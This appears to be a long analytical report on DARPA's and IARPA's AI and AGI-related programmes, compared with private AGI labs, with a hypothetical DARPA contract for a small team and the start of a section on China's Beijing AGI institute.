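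The people involved disagreed about the goal. In Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, the team leader Randall O'Reilly said the long-term aim was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem", after which machines could do virtually anything people do. David Gunning, the programme manager, wanted systems that were highly skilled at particular applications and could carry knowledge from one situation to a similar one. He said in the same article that DARPA did not want general computer systems that thought like humans. ARPA and its laboratories had differed in a similar way in the 1960s.

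One design shows what the first phase produced. DeJong, Samsonovich and Ascoli (2008), in *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture*, described a system with three building blocks:

- A schema is a reusable description of an object, relation or rule, such as "yield to the car on the right".
- A mental state groups several schemas under one point of view, such as what the system perceives now or expects to do next.
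- A cognitive map arranges memories by meaning, so that the system can find the relevant ones.

The team built a working prototype of the core components and thought that the design could support human-like learning and social behaviour. For a second phase, it proposed tests of memory for past events, understanding of other minds, self-awareness and "cognitive growth". The prototype covered only some components, so it was not evidence that the full system would pass these tests.

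DARPA did not go ahead with the second phase. It had set aside about $9.5 million for the designs and planned to spend another $50 million to $100 million over five years to build and test them. *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* (Coughlin, 2007) reported that rumours of cancellation had reached the researchers late in 2006, but nobody had told them officially, and DARPA's website was still inviting proposals in March 2007. Gunning then confirmed the cancellation by email. DARPA had also cancelled a related project on computer hardware.

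DARPA's spokeswoman cited "changing priorities" and said that the agency reviewed its programmes every 18 months. Academics suspected that money was moving to quicker projects for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, though an analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science had seen no convincing data for this. The programme was also very hard to define. Neurocritic (2009), a neuroscience blog, cited an initial list of some 400 functions of the human brain and included two readers' recollections of large egos competing for the money. O'Reilly conceded that progress would have been difficult to measure. One idea was to train the software on one video game and then grade it on a new one. This would have been a reasonable test of general learning, but DARPA ended the programme before anyone could try it.

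### SyNAPSE's brain-like chips

In 2008 DARPA tried to imitate the brain in hardware. Its call for proposals, reproduced in Modha's *SyNAPSE* (2008), claimed that programmable machines were between a million and a billion times less efficient than biological systems in complex surroundings, partly because people had to write every algorithm. The SyNAPSE programme would develop "neuromorphic" machines, based on principles from nervous systems, that engineers could eventually enlarge to the scale of a brain. IBM, HRL Laboratories and Hewlett-Packard led the work. DARPA had awarded HRL roughly $35 million by 2011 and, according to IBM (2014), had paid IBM's team about $53 million by August 2014.

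An ordinary computer constantly moves data between its processor and its memory, which takes time and energy. IBM's TrueNorth chip put memory and processing together in 4,096 small cores and used power only when an artificial neuron sent a signal. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) reports that the chip had a million neurons and 256 million synapses (the connections between neurons) and drew less than a tenth of a watt. In pattern-recognition tests, it used about a hundredth of the energy conventional systems needed.

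IBM's long-term target was 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses in a shoebox, according to Popular Science's *New Computer Chip Modeled on a Living Brain Can Learn and Remember*. One chip had a ten-thousandth as many neurons and less than a three-hundred-thousandth as many synapses. Modha (2014), who led IBM's team, stressed that they had "not built the brain, or any brain". Existing programming methods did not suit the chip, so the team also had to write a new language, simulator and libraries. IBM still hoped to build systems that learned in the real world.

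By then DARPA was recommending the TrueNorth chip for drones, ground robots and soldiers who carried heavy batteries. These were sensible military uses, but much narrower than the "useful, intelligent machines" of the 2008 plan. In 2016 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory acquired a 16-chip system, which Modha (2016) announced in *A Scale-up Synaptic Supercomputer (NS16e)*. Most of the field had meanwhile settled on graphics processors, which were less efficient than TrueNorth at some tasks but far easier to use for training large neural networks.

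### MICrONS and the mouse

IARPA's Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) programme drew more heavily on biology. According to IARPA's *MICrONS*, it aimed to close the gap between human analysts and automatic pattern recognition. People can learn to recognise an object from a few examples and still identify it when it is distorted or partly hidden. IARPA wanted to measure the circuits of a mouse's visual cortex to find the algorithms that make this possible. The project began in 2016 and cost $100 million, according to Zimmer (2025).

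Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, explained how the teams did it:

1. At Baylor College of Medicine, researchers showed films to a mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons.
2. At the Allen Institute, others cut the same cubic millimetre of brain into nearly 28,000 slices, working in shifts around the clock for 12 days in case the machine failed.
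3. Five automated electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices.
4. At Princeton, software reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses from the images, and people corrected a sample of the results.
5. The researchers then matched the recorded neurons to the cells in the map.

The map was a remarkable scientific result. In 1979 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had used exactly this kind of map as his example of something it was useless to ask for.

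The benefit to AI was much smaller. IARPA says that an algorithm informed by neuroscience first outperformed the state of the art in 2019, and that the teams eventually delivered algorithms that coped better with noise in difficult images. This is useful to an intelligence analyst, but it is far from reverse-engineering the cortex's methods. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* is more optimistic, saying that after ten years the answer to whether brain research can improve AI is "closer to 'yes'". The initiative also helped fund the research, and most of the findings described in the piece concern the brain.

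So far AI has mostly helped neuroscience rather than the reverse, and IARPA's AI programme has in effect become a neuroscience programme. Bae and colleagues used convolutional neural networks, a standard form of deep learning, to trace the cells. A companion paper, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, used another AI model to predict how the mouse's neurons would respond to new images. The National Institutes of Health is now paying for work towards a map of the whole mouse brain, which is about 500 times larger than the piece these researchers mapped.

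### AI Next, lifelong learning and common sense

In September 2018 DARPA announced the AI Next campaign, with funding of more than $2 billion over several years. VentureBeat put this at about $400 million a year for five years, when the agency's annual budget was about $3 billion. Some of the money went to existing programmes. Defense One's *DARPA kicks off $2B AI initiative* lists three of them, which covered communication between people and computers, AI that can explain its decisions, and machine learning for radio signals.

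DARPA divided the history of AI into three waves. In the first, experts wrote rules by hand. In the second, programs learned statistical patterns from large amounts of data. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* argues that second-wave methods had a serious weakness, because collecting, labelling and checking enough data was "prohibitively costly and time-consuming". DARPA wanted AI Next to begin a third wave, in which machines would understand context and reason about unfamiliar situations.

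Lifelong Learning Machines, which had started in 2017 under the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, aimed to build machines that keep learning while in use, as animals do. An ordinary neural network trained on a second task often loses its ability to do the first, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually avoid this by training a network once and then freezing its parameters, so it stops learning when people start to use it. The programme's teams gave their systems series of tasks and measured whether the systems retained old skills, whether earlier learning helped with later tasks, and how they compared with a system trained on one task alone.

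These were good tests of an ability that AGI would probably need. Several teams reduced forgetting in games and simulated driving or flying, but none produced a general learner that could move between different kinds of work over a long period. Commercial language models instead learned a vast amount before release. They could use new information in a conversation, but did not normally update their underlying networks as they worked.

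Machine Common Sense, which Gunning also managed at first, had two parts. In one, researchers tried to build a machine with the knowledge infants acquire by about 18 months, such as that solid objects do not pass through each other and that people act for reasons. They tested it much as psychologists test babies, by showing it possible and impossible events and checking whether it reacted to them differently. In the other, researchers gathered common-sense knowledge from text and tested it with written questions.

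The infant programme did not produce a machine with a toddler's abilities, and large language models overtook much of the work on written questions. DARPA also helped to pay for WinoGrande, which developers used to test these models. It is a large set of sentences in which a reader has to use common sense to choose the right word. In 2023 OpenAI, which had taken a different approach from DARPA's, reported that GPT-4 answered 87.5 per cent of these correctly, compared with about 94 per cent for people.

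AI Next also paid for many short projects. Under one scheme, researchers had 18 months to find out whether an idea was feasible, and DARPA aimed to have them start within three months of announcing the topic. These short projects let the agency test unusual ideas cheaply, but they could not sustain a team that needed ten years and a steadily growing supply of computers.

### The independent AGI teams

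Ben Goertzel founded one of the best-known early groups, the company Novamente, in 2001, after his previous AI company ran out of money. In 2008 he and his colleagues released part of its software as OpenCog, a free project that outsiders could join. They combined several methods, including logical reasoning and programs that evolve by trial and error, around a common store of knowledge. The approach had much in common with CALO and BICA. Goertzel could pursue it for decades because no programme manager could cancel it, but he had to fit it around commercial contracts, small grants and volunteers' time.

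DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was equally open about wanting AGI but found much richer supporters. Its founders raised money from private investors such as Peter Thiel before selling the company to Google in 2014. They focused on neural networks that learned by trial and error, and in 2013 they showed that one design could learn several Atari games from the screen and the score. This resembled O'Reilly's proposed test for BICA, except that DeepMind trained a new network for each game. In 2017, the year Lifelong Learning Machines began, DeepMind also published a method to reduce catastrophic forgetting.

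OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with pledges of $1 billion from Elon Musk and others, but received only about $130 million in donations. It tried robotics and games before concentrating on increasingly large language models. When donations could no longer cover the cost of computers, it set up a for-profit company in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

| Project | Who paid | Main bet | How long it could continue |
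|---|---|---|---|
| CALO | DARPA | One assistant that combined many kinds of learning | Five years |
| BICA | DARPA | The overall design of the human brain | About a year of design work |
| SyNAPSE | DARPA and the companies that took part | Efficient chips modelled on neurons | Several phases from 2008 |
| MICrONS | IARPA, later with the National Institutes of Health | Algorithms found in the wiring of the cortex | About ten years, increasingly as neuroscience |
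| Novamente and OpenCog | Clients, small grants and volunteers | Several methods that shared one store of knowledge | Decades, on a small scale |
| DeepMind | Private investors, then Google | Neural networks that learned by trial and error | As long as Google would cover its losses |
| OpenAI | Donors, then Microsoft and other investors | Ever larger neural networks | As long as results attracted more money |

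Goertzel had plenty of patience, so patience alone did not decide the outcome. DeepMind and OpenAI could change their methods without asking a sponsor to approve a new programme, and when a method worked they could spend far more on it. DeepMind lost about £470 million (roughly $600 million) in 2018, more than DARPA planned to spend each year on all of AI Next. A DARPA manager could not have matched this, even with a director who believed in AGI.

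### What researchers thought of military money

Many of the scientists who worked on BICA were glad of DARPA's support and sorry to lose it. O'Reilly told Coughlin that only DARPA could pay for truly speculative research by people from such different fields. Mark Gluck, a neuroscientist at Rutgers University, agreed that nobody would simulate the whole brain without the agency. Gluck also told Neurology Reviews that the new systems might replace soldiers in many battlefield situations.

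Other researchers avoided military funding. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main inventors of deep learning, left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to depend on the Pentagon. DeepMind's founders were widely reported to have made a ban on military use of their technology a condition of the company's sale to Google in 2014. These examples show that a defence agency could lose access to some very good people simply because it was a defence agency, and that by then those people could find a better offer elsewhere. They do not show what most AGI researchers believed.

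### Who paid for deep learning and language models

The American military was one of several sponsors of deep learning. The Office of Naval Research helped fund the 1986 work that popularised backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. When many researchers lost interest in neural networks, Canadian public money helped Hinton's group in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal to continue. Bell Laboratories supported Yann LeCun's early networks for reading handwriting. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an important image-recognition contest with a network trained on two commercial graphics cards, and the large technology companies began to invest heavily.

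DARPA began funding deep learning before that contest, earlier than most investors but later than the Canadian funders. From about 2009, its Deep Learning programme supported groups including Andrew Ng's at Stanford and LeCun's at New York University.

Language models depended even more on private companies. In 2014, Bengio's group published an influential form of "attention", which lets a network select the relevant words in a passage. Google researchers built the transformer around this idea in 2017, and nearly all large language models since then have used some version of that design. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018. DARPA contributed indirectly. Its speech and translation programmes had trained researchers, and the Google team evaluated its first transformers with BLEU, a measure of translation quality that IBM had developed with DARPA money.

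### Did AI Next lay the groundwork?

Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, credited the agency with a larger role in his May 2026 speech. In Zoldi's paraphrase, he said that DARPA bet $2 billion on AI in 2018 and launched 130 programmes, which laid the groundwork for the capabilities now changing business and defence.

The 130 programmes may well include many that AI Next did not start, since DARPA's description of the campaign includes both new and existing programmes and mentions more than 60 existing ones that used AI. If $2 billion were divided equally among the 130, each would get about $15 million, a tenth of what CALO cost.

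The claim is wrong for large language models, because Google had published the transformer and OpenAI had released its first GPT before DARPA announced AI Next. The campaign's main argument also favoured other approaches, since DARPA expected the cost of labelled data to hold back statistical learning. Language models mostly avoid that cost because they learn to predict the next word, which ordinary text already supplies. DARPA funded research on learning with fewer labels, but private laboratories found the solution that mattered most.

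Winchell's claim is more plausible if he meant AI in general. AI Next supported work on explaining a model's decisions, defending it against deliberate deception and running it on less power. All of this matters to an army and may have helped companies too, but Zoldi does not name a programme whose results went into a leading commercial model. DARPA has a stronger claim to have contributed through its earlier funding of speech, translation and deep learning, which came before the breakthroughs and helped train some of the people who made them.

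## DARPA beside the AGI companies in 2026

By 2026 the companies trying to build AGI were spending more than DARPA could, and the agency's AI programmes mostly concerned problems that companies had less commercial reason to solve. A small AGI team that took DARPA's money would probably have to work on one of those problems, under terms very different from a donor's or an investor's.

### The budgets

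Congress gave DARPA $4.322 billion in regular funding for fiscal 2026. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's annual list of research budgets, shows another $467 million from a separate 2025 spending law and a request for $5.04 billion for fiscal 2027.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled after the first quarter and Tom's Hardware reported. DARPA's regular budget is about 0.6 per cent of that. Even the Pentagon's entire budget for research, development and testing, which also pays for new missiles, aircraft and satellites, was $210 billion, or 29 per cent of the companies' total.

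These sums pay for different things. Capital spending buys buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years, and the companies also use them for search, advertising and cloud services. Much of DARPA's money pays for researchers' time, which the companies count separately from capital spending, and only part of DARPA's money goes to computing. The four companies also only partly overlap with the AGI companies. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from others.

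DARPA's spending on AI is also hard to measure. In fiscal 2025 its budget had a $353 million line for applied research on information and communications technology, about 8 per cent of the total, but other lines also paid for AI. Since fiscal 2026 the budget has grouped applied research by military purpose. The largest line, at $1.3 billion, is "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics", and none is named after computing.

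A DARPA award of $1 million can pay for a good team to prove a theorem or try out an unusual learning method, but not to train a frontier model. That was the limit for each of the short AI projects DARPA ran under AI Next, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2019). Granted AI, a funding database, lists a limit of $2 million for the first 16 months of MATHBAC, a 2026 programme on the mathematics of communication between AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

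| | DARPA | AGI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $4.3 billion from Congress in fiscal 2026, for every field it covers | Investors, customers and parent companies, who can add more when results are good |
| Computing power | Research teams use their own or rent it; companies sometimes lend models | Very large data centres, owned or rented |
| Staff and tenure | About 200 government employees; programme managers stay for three to five years | Up to thousands of employees, with no fixed term |
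| Goal | To create and prevent technological surprise | AGI or beyond, with products to sell on the way |
| Test of success | Milestones and evaluations that the manager sets in advance | Benchmarks, sales and the next investment |
| Publication | Usually free for fundamental research; other work may need permission | The company decides, and often keeps its best methods secret |
| Ownership of results | The research team usually keeps them and gives the government a licence | The company owns them |

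### What DARPA says it is for

In a 2024 interview with CSIS, Matt Turek doubted that scale alone would produce human-level AI. The scaling laws of the time described how a model's accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) improved steadily as developers added data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Optimists argued that a model could keep improving only by forming an internal picture of the world, and that this would make it intelligent. Turek accepted the measured trend but regarded the rest as a hypothesis. He thought better designs and algorithms would be critical.

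He was partly right, because developers have since relied on new training methods as well as scale. But the companies developed many of those methods themselves, so the limits of scaling were a weak reason to expect that AGI would need DARPA.

The position Winchell set out in May 2026 holds whether or not scaling works. As Zoldi reports it, DARPA works on what commercial AI "cannot or will not do". Winchell wants systems that run a thousand times faster or use far less power. He also wants to use formal methods, mathematical proofs that a system meets a specification, to verify how models behave. In April he had told reporters that DARPA's interest in AI extended to chip design, data centres and energy supply, according to ENTER.CO's *Las startups no pueden tocar 100 puertas* (2026).

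Some of these goals suit a defence agency better than others. Companies have strong reasons to make models faster and cheaper, so DARPA's money is useful there mainly for approaches too risky for them to try. Companies have less reason to pay for proofs, since ordinary customers seldom demand that much reliability.

Several recent DARPA programmes concern the reliability of AI. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, which aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, software that draws conclusions by explicit logical steps. DARPA objects that companies tend to add a reasoning tool to a language model after it is built, which gives only weak assurance. It wants researchers to integrate the two from the start, so that people can check the logic behind an answer. AI Forge, a joint programme with the National Science Foundation, will ask universities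 to work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack, according to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*.

DARPA sometimes uses grander language. A call for ideas from late 2025 listed "transformative AI" as one of its four subjects, alongside secure software, cyber security and "fighting in the information domain" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence*, 2025). A team could perhaps pitch AGI research under that heading, but the heading alone is little evidence that DARPA wants to build AGI.

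### AI Quantified

A developer can test a model on a thousand questions, but the score does not guarantee how well it will answer the next one. The AI Quantified programme is looking for mathematical methods that would provide such guarantees. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for proposals, sets out the problem at three levels:

- **Specific problems.** Researchers use a model's results on some questions to predict its results on others. The prediction should be within 5 per cent of the actual test value.
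- **Classes of problems.** They try to identify underlying abilities and predict how a model will perform across a whole class, including problems that combine several abilities.
- **Architectures.** They start with a class of problems, such as logical reasoning, and work out which model design would handle it best. Some of the proposed methods could do this before anyone trains the model.

One group of teams develops the mathematics and another tests it at scale. No organisation may do both, which stops researchers from marking their own work. The schedule has two 18-month phases, and proposers had to budget for a start in January 2025. On that timetable the first phase ended in July 2026, but DARPA does not appear to have published results showing whether the teams met the 5 per cent target.

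Success would help officers know in advance which tasks a model was likely to fail, which is one of the main obstacles to military use of general-purpose AI. But the plan was to test the methods on open models that researchers can inspect and retrain, such as Meta's Llama and Microsoft's small phi-2. The methods might not work as well on much larger commercial models, and companies might not allow the necessary access.

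The programme also starts from a disputed assumption. DARPA says recent research has traced the seemingly sudden emergence of abilities in larger models to poor scoring. The 2023 paper it cites, by Schaeffer and colleagues, showed that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, but it did not prove that every ability improves predictably. If some appear abruptly, the method could fail on the new abilities that would matter most in a system approaching AGI.

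### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA used companies' frontier models for its AI Cyber Challenge instead of trying to build one. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the competitors access to their models. Perri Adams, the programme manager who designed the contest, had used her connections to bring the companies in. The teams built systems to find and repair security flaws automatically in open-source software, especially software used in critical infrastructure. Turek told CSIS that the companies would learn about a promising use for their products and might find a business in it.

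DARPA held the final in Las Vegas in August 2025, after planting flaws in real open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. The winner, Team Atlanta, included researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, and received $4 million.

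In 2024 Turek guessed that a good entry might combine language models with older, more symbolic techniques. Team Atlanta's system took much the same approach, using language models alongside tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs to make it fail. According to Gregory Allen, who interviewed Turek, no team in DARPA's similar 2016 contest used machine learning.

The contest is the best recent example of DARPA getting a lot for its money. DARPA chose a problem of public importance, wrote a fair test and offered prizes, while the companies provided the most expensive component. The 18 genuine flaws are the more convincing result, because planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that have gone unnoticed for years. But DARPA could run the contest this way only because the companies agreed to help. Other Pentagon offices buy access to frontier models, which gives the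 department a firmer claim on them than a loan does.

### AI-flown fighters

In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA and the Air Force had converted a group of F-16s with a kit that connects an AI agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A human pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control.

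The work followed flights of the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind research aircraft in which an AI agent had flown mock dogfights. Researchers can use several converted F-16s to try different agents on an aircraft that the Air Force already uses in large numbers. The next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), will test several agents in flight and prepare for human pilots to direct teams of uncrewed aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes the next step as combat beyond visual range.

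That is harder, because an agent has to act on sensor data that may be incomplete or deliberately misleading. The programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it. DARPA's announcement gives no figures for how well the agent flew or fought, so it is better evidence that the test aircraft is useful than that the AI pilot is capable. It is not evidence of progress towards AGI, because an agent can become very good at flying a fighter without being able to do anything else.

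The programme also shows how DARPA copes with turnover. "Everyone is on a clock at DARPA," Turek told CSIS. Valpiani was due to leave in the same month as the announcement, and Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland was taking over. Terry Wilson of the Air Force Research Laboratory stayed on as deputy programme manager for continuity. An AGI programme would need a similar partner to preserve what earlier managers had learned, and it is not obvious which military laboratory could do this.

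### Many agents working together

According to Zoldi, Winchell had approved a new programme on security and consensus among AI agents about three weeks before his speech. This was probably Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE), which DARPA opened for proposals in June. DICE would let a varied group of agents carry out long missions without a central controller, even if an enemy disrupts their communications or takes over some of them.

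DARPA's *DICE Proposers Day 2026* (2026) divides the work into three parts. In the first, researchers will develop a protocol for the agents to split a mission into tasks and adapt when some agents fail or spread false information. In the second, they will add a control to each agent to limit what the group does. The third will test the results. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence* explains that the control would act while a model is reasoning. It should keep each agent in its assigned role and the whole group in line with the commander's intent.

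One proposed method is Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus, which lets a group agree even if some members are faulty, meaning that they fail or lie. In the classical version, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* faulty ones, so ten agents could tolerate three. This guarantee could be misleading for AI, because if all ten agents run the same model, one deceptive message might fool most of them at once. Using different models would help only if they did not share the same weaknesses. Even if the agents agreed, they might still have misunderstood the commander.

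DICE is probably closer to the problems of AGI than the F-16 flights are. AI companies want agents that work together for long periods, and have to keep them under control. But a company can usually run them in its own data centre, with a reliable connection and a central record of what they do. DARPA has to plan for an enemy who cuts the connection and captures some of the machines.

### IARPA's narrower projects

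IARPA's recent AI work is more practical than its attempt to learn from the mouse brain. In April 2026 it announced five programmes, which Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, describes:

- ARCADE would help engineers choose components and design electrical circuits.
- COSMIC would combine commercial satellite data with other location data, and use AI agents to answer analysts' questions.
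- DECIPHER would interpret new slang and coded language as its meaning changes.
- LocUS would work out where someone filmed a video, partly from its sounds.
- MOVES would use video to assess neurological conditions from a distance.

COSMIC comes closest to a general analyst, though it still concentrates on geographical data. IARPA plans to draw on commercial technology and pay companies to develop prototypes through "other transactions", flexible agreements that DARPA also uses. Intelligence agencies may get useful tools from this approach sooner than they would from another ten-year study of the cortex. A team with a new theory of general intelligence would have trouble fitting it into any of the five.

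### A hypothetical contract with a small AGI team

Suppose that eight independent researchers want to build a general learner, a program that keeps learning new skills while people use it. They have no product. DARPA offers them $6 million over four years if they concentrate on learning without forgetting. DARPA's calls from 2019 and 2024 contain real terms that could apply to such a contract, though terms vary between programmes and neither call offered a full four years.

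**Applying.** The team would have to turn a broad research goal into a schedule. For AI Quantified, DARPA asked for a two-page abstract within three weeks and later for a detailed sequence of tasks. The planned start was about seven months after the call. The 2019 scheme for AI Next's short projects was meant to be faster. A small team could manage either process, but researchers exploring general intelligence may not know in advance what they should be doing in the third year.

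Under the 2019 terms, DARPA would pay fixed amounts as the team completed agreed milestones. For example, it might make 12 payments of $500,000, one every four months. If an experiment in the tenth month showed that the whole design was wrong, the researchers ought to abandon it, but they might need the next payment for salaries and so have a reason to finish the demonstration anyway. They would also be tempted to choose safe milestones at the start.

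DARPA is more tolerant of failure than this suggests. Zoldi reports that Winchell told his audience in May that an optical atomic clock had needed four successive attempts before it was ready for the private sector. A sympathetic manager could renegotiate the milestones if the failure taught the team something, but that manager might leave before the contract ends.

A four-year plan would not guarantee four years of money. In the 2019 scheme the second phase was optional, and DARPA could fund all, some or none of the teams depending on their results and its own budget. If the hypothetical contract had an 18-month first phase, the team could count on about $2.25 million, so it would be unwise to promise anyone a four-year job or sign a long lease on computers.

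Supervision in AI Quantified includes monthly calls, site visits and seven three-day trips over three years, so the meetings would take little of the team's time. The evaluations could affect the research more. If outside evaluators tested the learner on a fixed series of games, the team would have a strong reason to make it good at those games, even if another design would generalise better. Speech researchers faced much the same problem in the 1970s.

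The team would probably be free to publish basic results about learning. DARPA expected no restrictions on fundamental research under AI Quantified, but the government had the sole right to decide what was fundamental. In 2019, DARPA expected some teams to need its permission before publishing anything about their projects. The rule would apply where results were likely to reveal the performance of military systems, or to reveal manufacturing technology that was unique and critical to defence. The team might therefore be free to publish its work on a learner that played games, but face restrictions after adapting the same learner to a military drone.

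The contract could also push the team to be more open than it wanted. For AI Quantified, DARPA strongly encouraged teams to release their software under permissive licences and required them to sign agreements about sharing information with the other contractors. Most academics would welcome this, but an AGI team might want to keep a powerful method private for commercial reasons or because it feared misuse.

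**Export rules and foreign staff.** Suppose two of the eight researchers are foreign nationals without permanent residence in the United States. Neither call would automatically exclude them, but they would have to comply with export controls and security rules. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even in the same office. Published fundamental research is largely exempt. If the government restricted the team's work, the two might need export licences or have to leave the project.

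DARPA may also assess senior researchers for undue foreign influence before it awards a grant or cooperative agreement for fundamental research, even if the team intends to publish everything. A researcher's close ties to a foreign university could delay an award or make it riskier to apply.

The team, rather than the government, would normally own the learner. Under the 2019 terms, the team would keep its data and software and could use them commercially, subject to export controls and any classification. The government would receive a licence, and the two sides would negotiate its scope. For AI Quantified, DARPA also considered whether a proposal's intellectual property terms would make the technology harder to pass on, so a team could weaken its bid by offering only a very narrow licence.

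This would be a reasonable deal for most start-ups, because DARPA takes no shares. It could be a serious problem for researchers who want to decide later whether the military may use their work. Depending on the licence, they might not be able to withdraw permission if they discover that their method is much more powerful than they expected.

On these terms, the milestones and the risk of cancellation would probably change the team's work more than secrecy would. The researchers could still own what they made and often publish it, but they would have to choose experiments that produced measurable results before the next funding decision. That might be good for a team that had spent years refining a theory without testing it, but much less suitable for one whose main idea needed a long period of failure before it worked.

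### Donors and investors

A philanthropic grant would usually leave the team freer. Donors often ask for reports and may want the results to be public, but they seldom require a licence for military use or a demonstration every few months. But many grants last only a year or two, and donors may give much less than they promised, as OpenAI's did. Few donors could pay for a frontier model.

Venture investors buy shares in the company and typically provide the money for each round up front. The hypothetical team could then drop a failed design without asking a programme manager to revise its milestones. Investors would expect a very large profit and probably join the board. They would not normally require the team to get permission to publish, but they might well prefer secrecy if publication helped a competitor. The team would also have to raise more money every year or two, and the project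 could end if it failed to do so.

Export controls apply whoever funds the research, but private money would spare the researchers the extra restrictions that a defence contract can impose. It would also give them less reason to adapt the learner to a military system, which could make the export controls stricter.

| | DARPA contract | Philanthropic grant | Venture investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pressure on the research | Reach the agreed milestones | Keep the donor's support | Show growth or a route to profit |
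| What the funder receives | A licence and a possible military technology | Results that further the donor's cause | Shares and some control of the company |
| Main risk to continued funding | DARPA does not fund the next phase | The donor loses interest or has no more money | Investors refuse the next round |

A team can use both DARPA funding and private investment. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) describes how DARPA's RACER programme, which began in 2021, developed software that lets vehicles drive off-road without a map or satellite navigation. Field AI and Overland AI grew out of research connected with the programme, and its manager, Stuart Young, has encouraged private investors to take the technology further. In such cases DARPA funds an idea while it is still too uncertain for most investors, and private investors later fund its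 development into a business.

Winchell wants more small companies to use this route. Zoldi reports him as saying that small businesses and companies new to defence work receive roughly a third of DARPA's money. According to ENTER.CO, he admits that start-ups have found the defence system hard to enter. DARPA now offers quicker initial assessments and tells applicants early if they are unsuitable. This would help the hypothetical team get started, and $6 million might be enough to show that its learner worked on a small scale. If the method then needed a frontier-sized training run, the team would probably have to seek investors or join one of the large companies.

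## China's state-backed AGI institute in Beijing

The Chinese state funds the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), whose only stated purpose is AGI. DARPA has avoided funding such an institute. BIGAI opened in late 2020 under the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu. He had spent the previous decade leading research for DARPA and the US Navy, so American defence agencies had paid for years of work on the ideas he took to Beijing.

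### Zhu's American grants

Zhu comes from Hubei province, took his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002, according to the South China Morning Post. His laboratory wanted computers to analyse a picture much as software analyses the grammar of a sentence. For a photograph of a football match, the program would draw a tree showing the players, the spectators and how they were related. *Scene-centric Joint Parsing of Cross-view Videos* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to several cameras, combining their views into a single description of the scene.

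DARPA had begun testing this approach in 2011. It gave nine university teams four years to build a system that could watch hours of video from different cameras and answer questions such as "What are people doing?" The Daily Bruin, UCLA's student newspaper, reported in 2016 that only Zhu's team finished and that the others had missed deadlines or given up. DARPA then paid Zhu's laboratory to work on cooperation between people and robots. One of the laboratory's robots watched videos of people folding shirts and then folded a pair of trousers.

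The values in this table come from the Daily Bruin. The last column shows what Zhu's own publications confirm.

| Grant | Reported value | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, understanding video | Up to $6.23 million | Zhu's biography for a talk |
| DARPA, people and robots | $5.23 million, to 2019 | The biography names a DARPA project that is probably this one |
| Navy, two grants for university teams | $20 million together, 2010–2020 | The biography, and an award number in the 2017 paper |
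| DARPA, AI that explains its decisions | Awarded after the article | An award number in the 2017 paper |

The biography accompanied Zhu's Princeton talk, *A Cognitive Architecture for Human-Robot Collaborations*. The biography and the 2017 paper are good evidence of who paid, but neither gives a sum. The Daily Bruin put Zhu's joint grants for the decade at nearly $35 million, but his own laboratory would have received only part of this. UCLA's page for one Navy project lists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jitendra Malik of Berkeley and other prominent researchers as team members.

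Politicians in Washington use a figure of at least $30 million, which comes from a November 2023 Newsweek investigation. Newsweek also found that the Office of Naval Research awarded $1.2 million in 2021, after Zhu had moved to China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) describes the recipient as a project "once led by" Zhu. The Navy therefore continued to fund his former project, which is less damning than sending money to Zhu in Beijing.

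### The institute and its method

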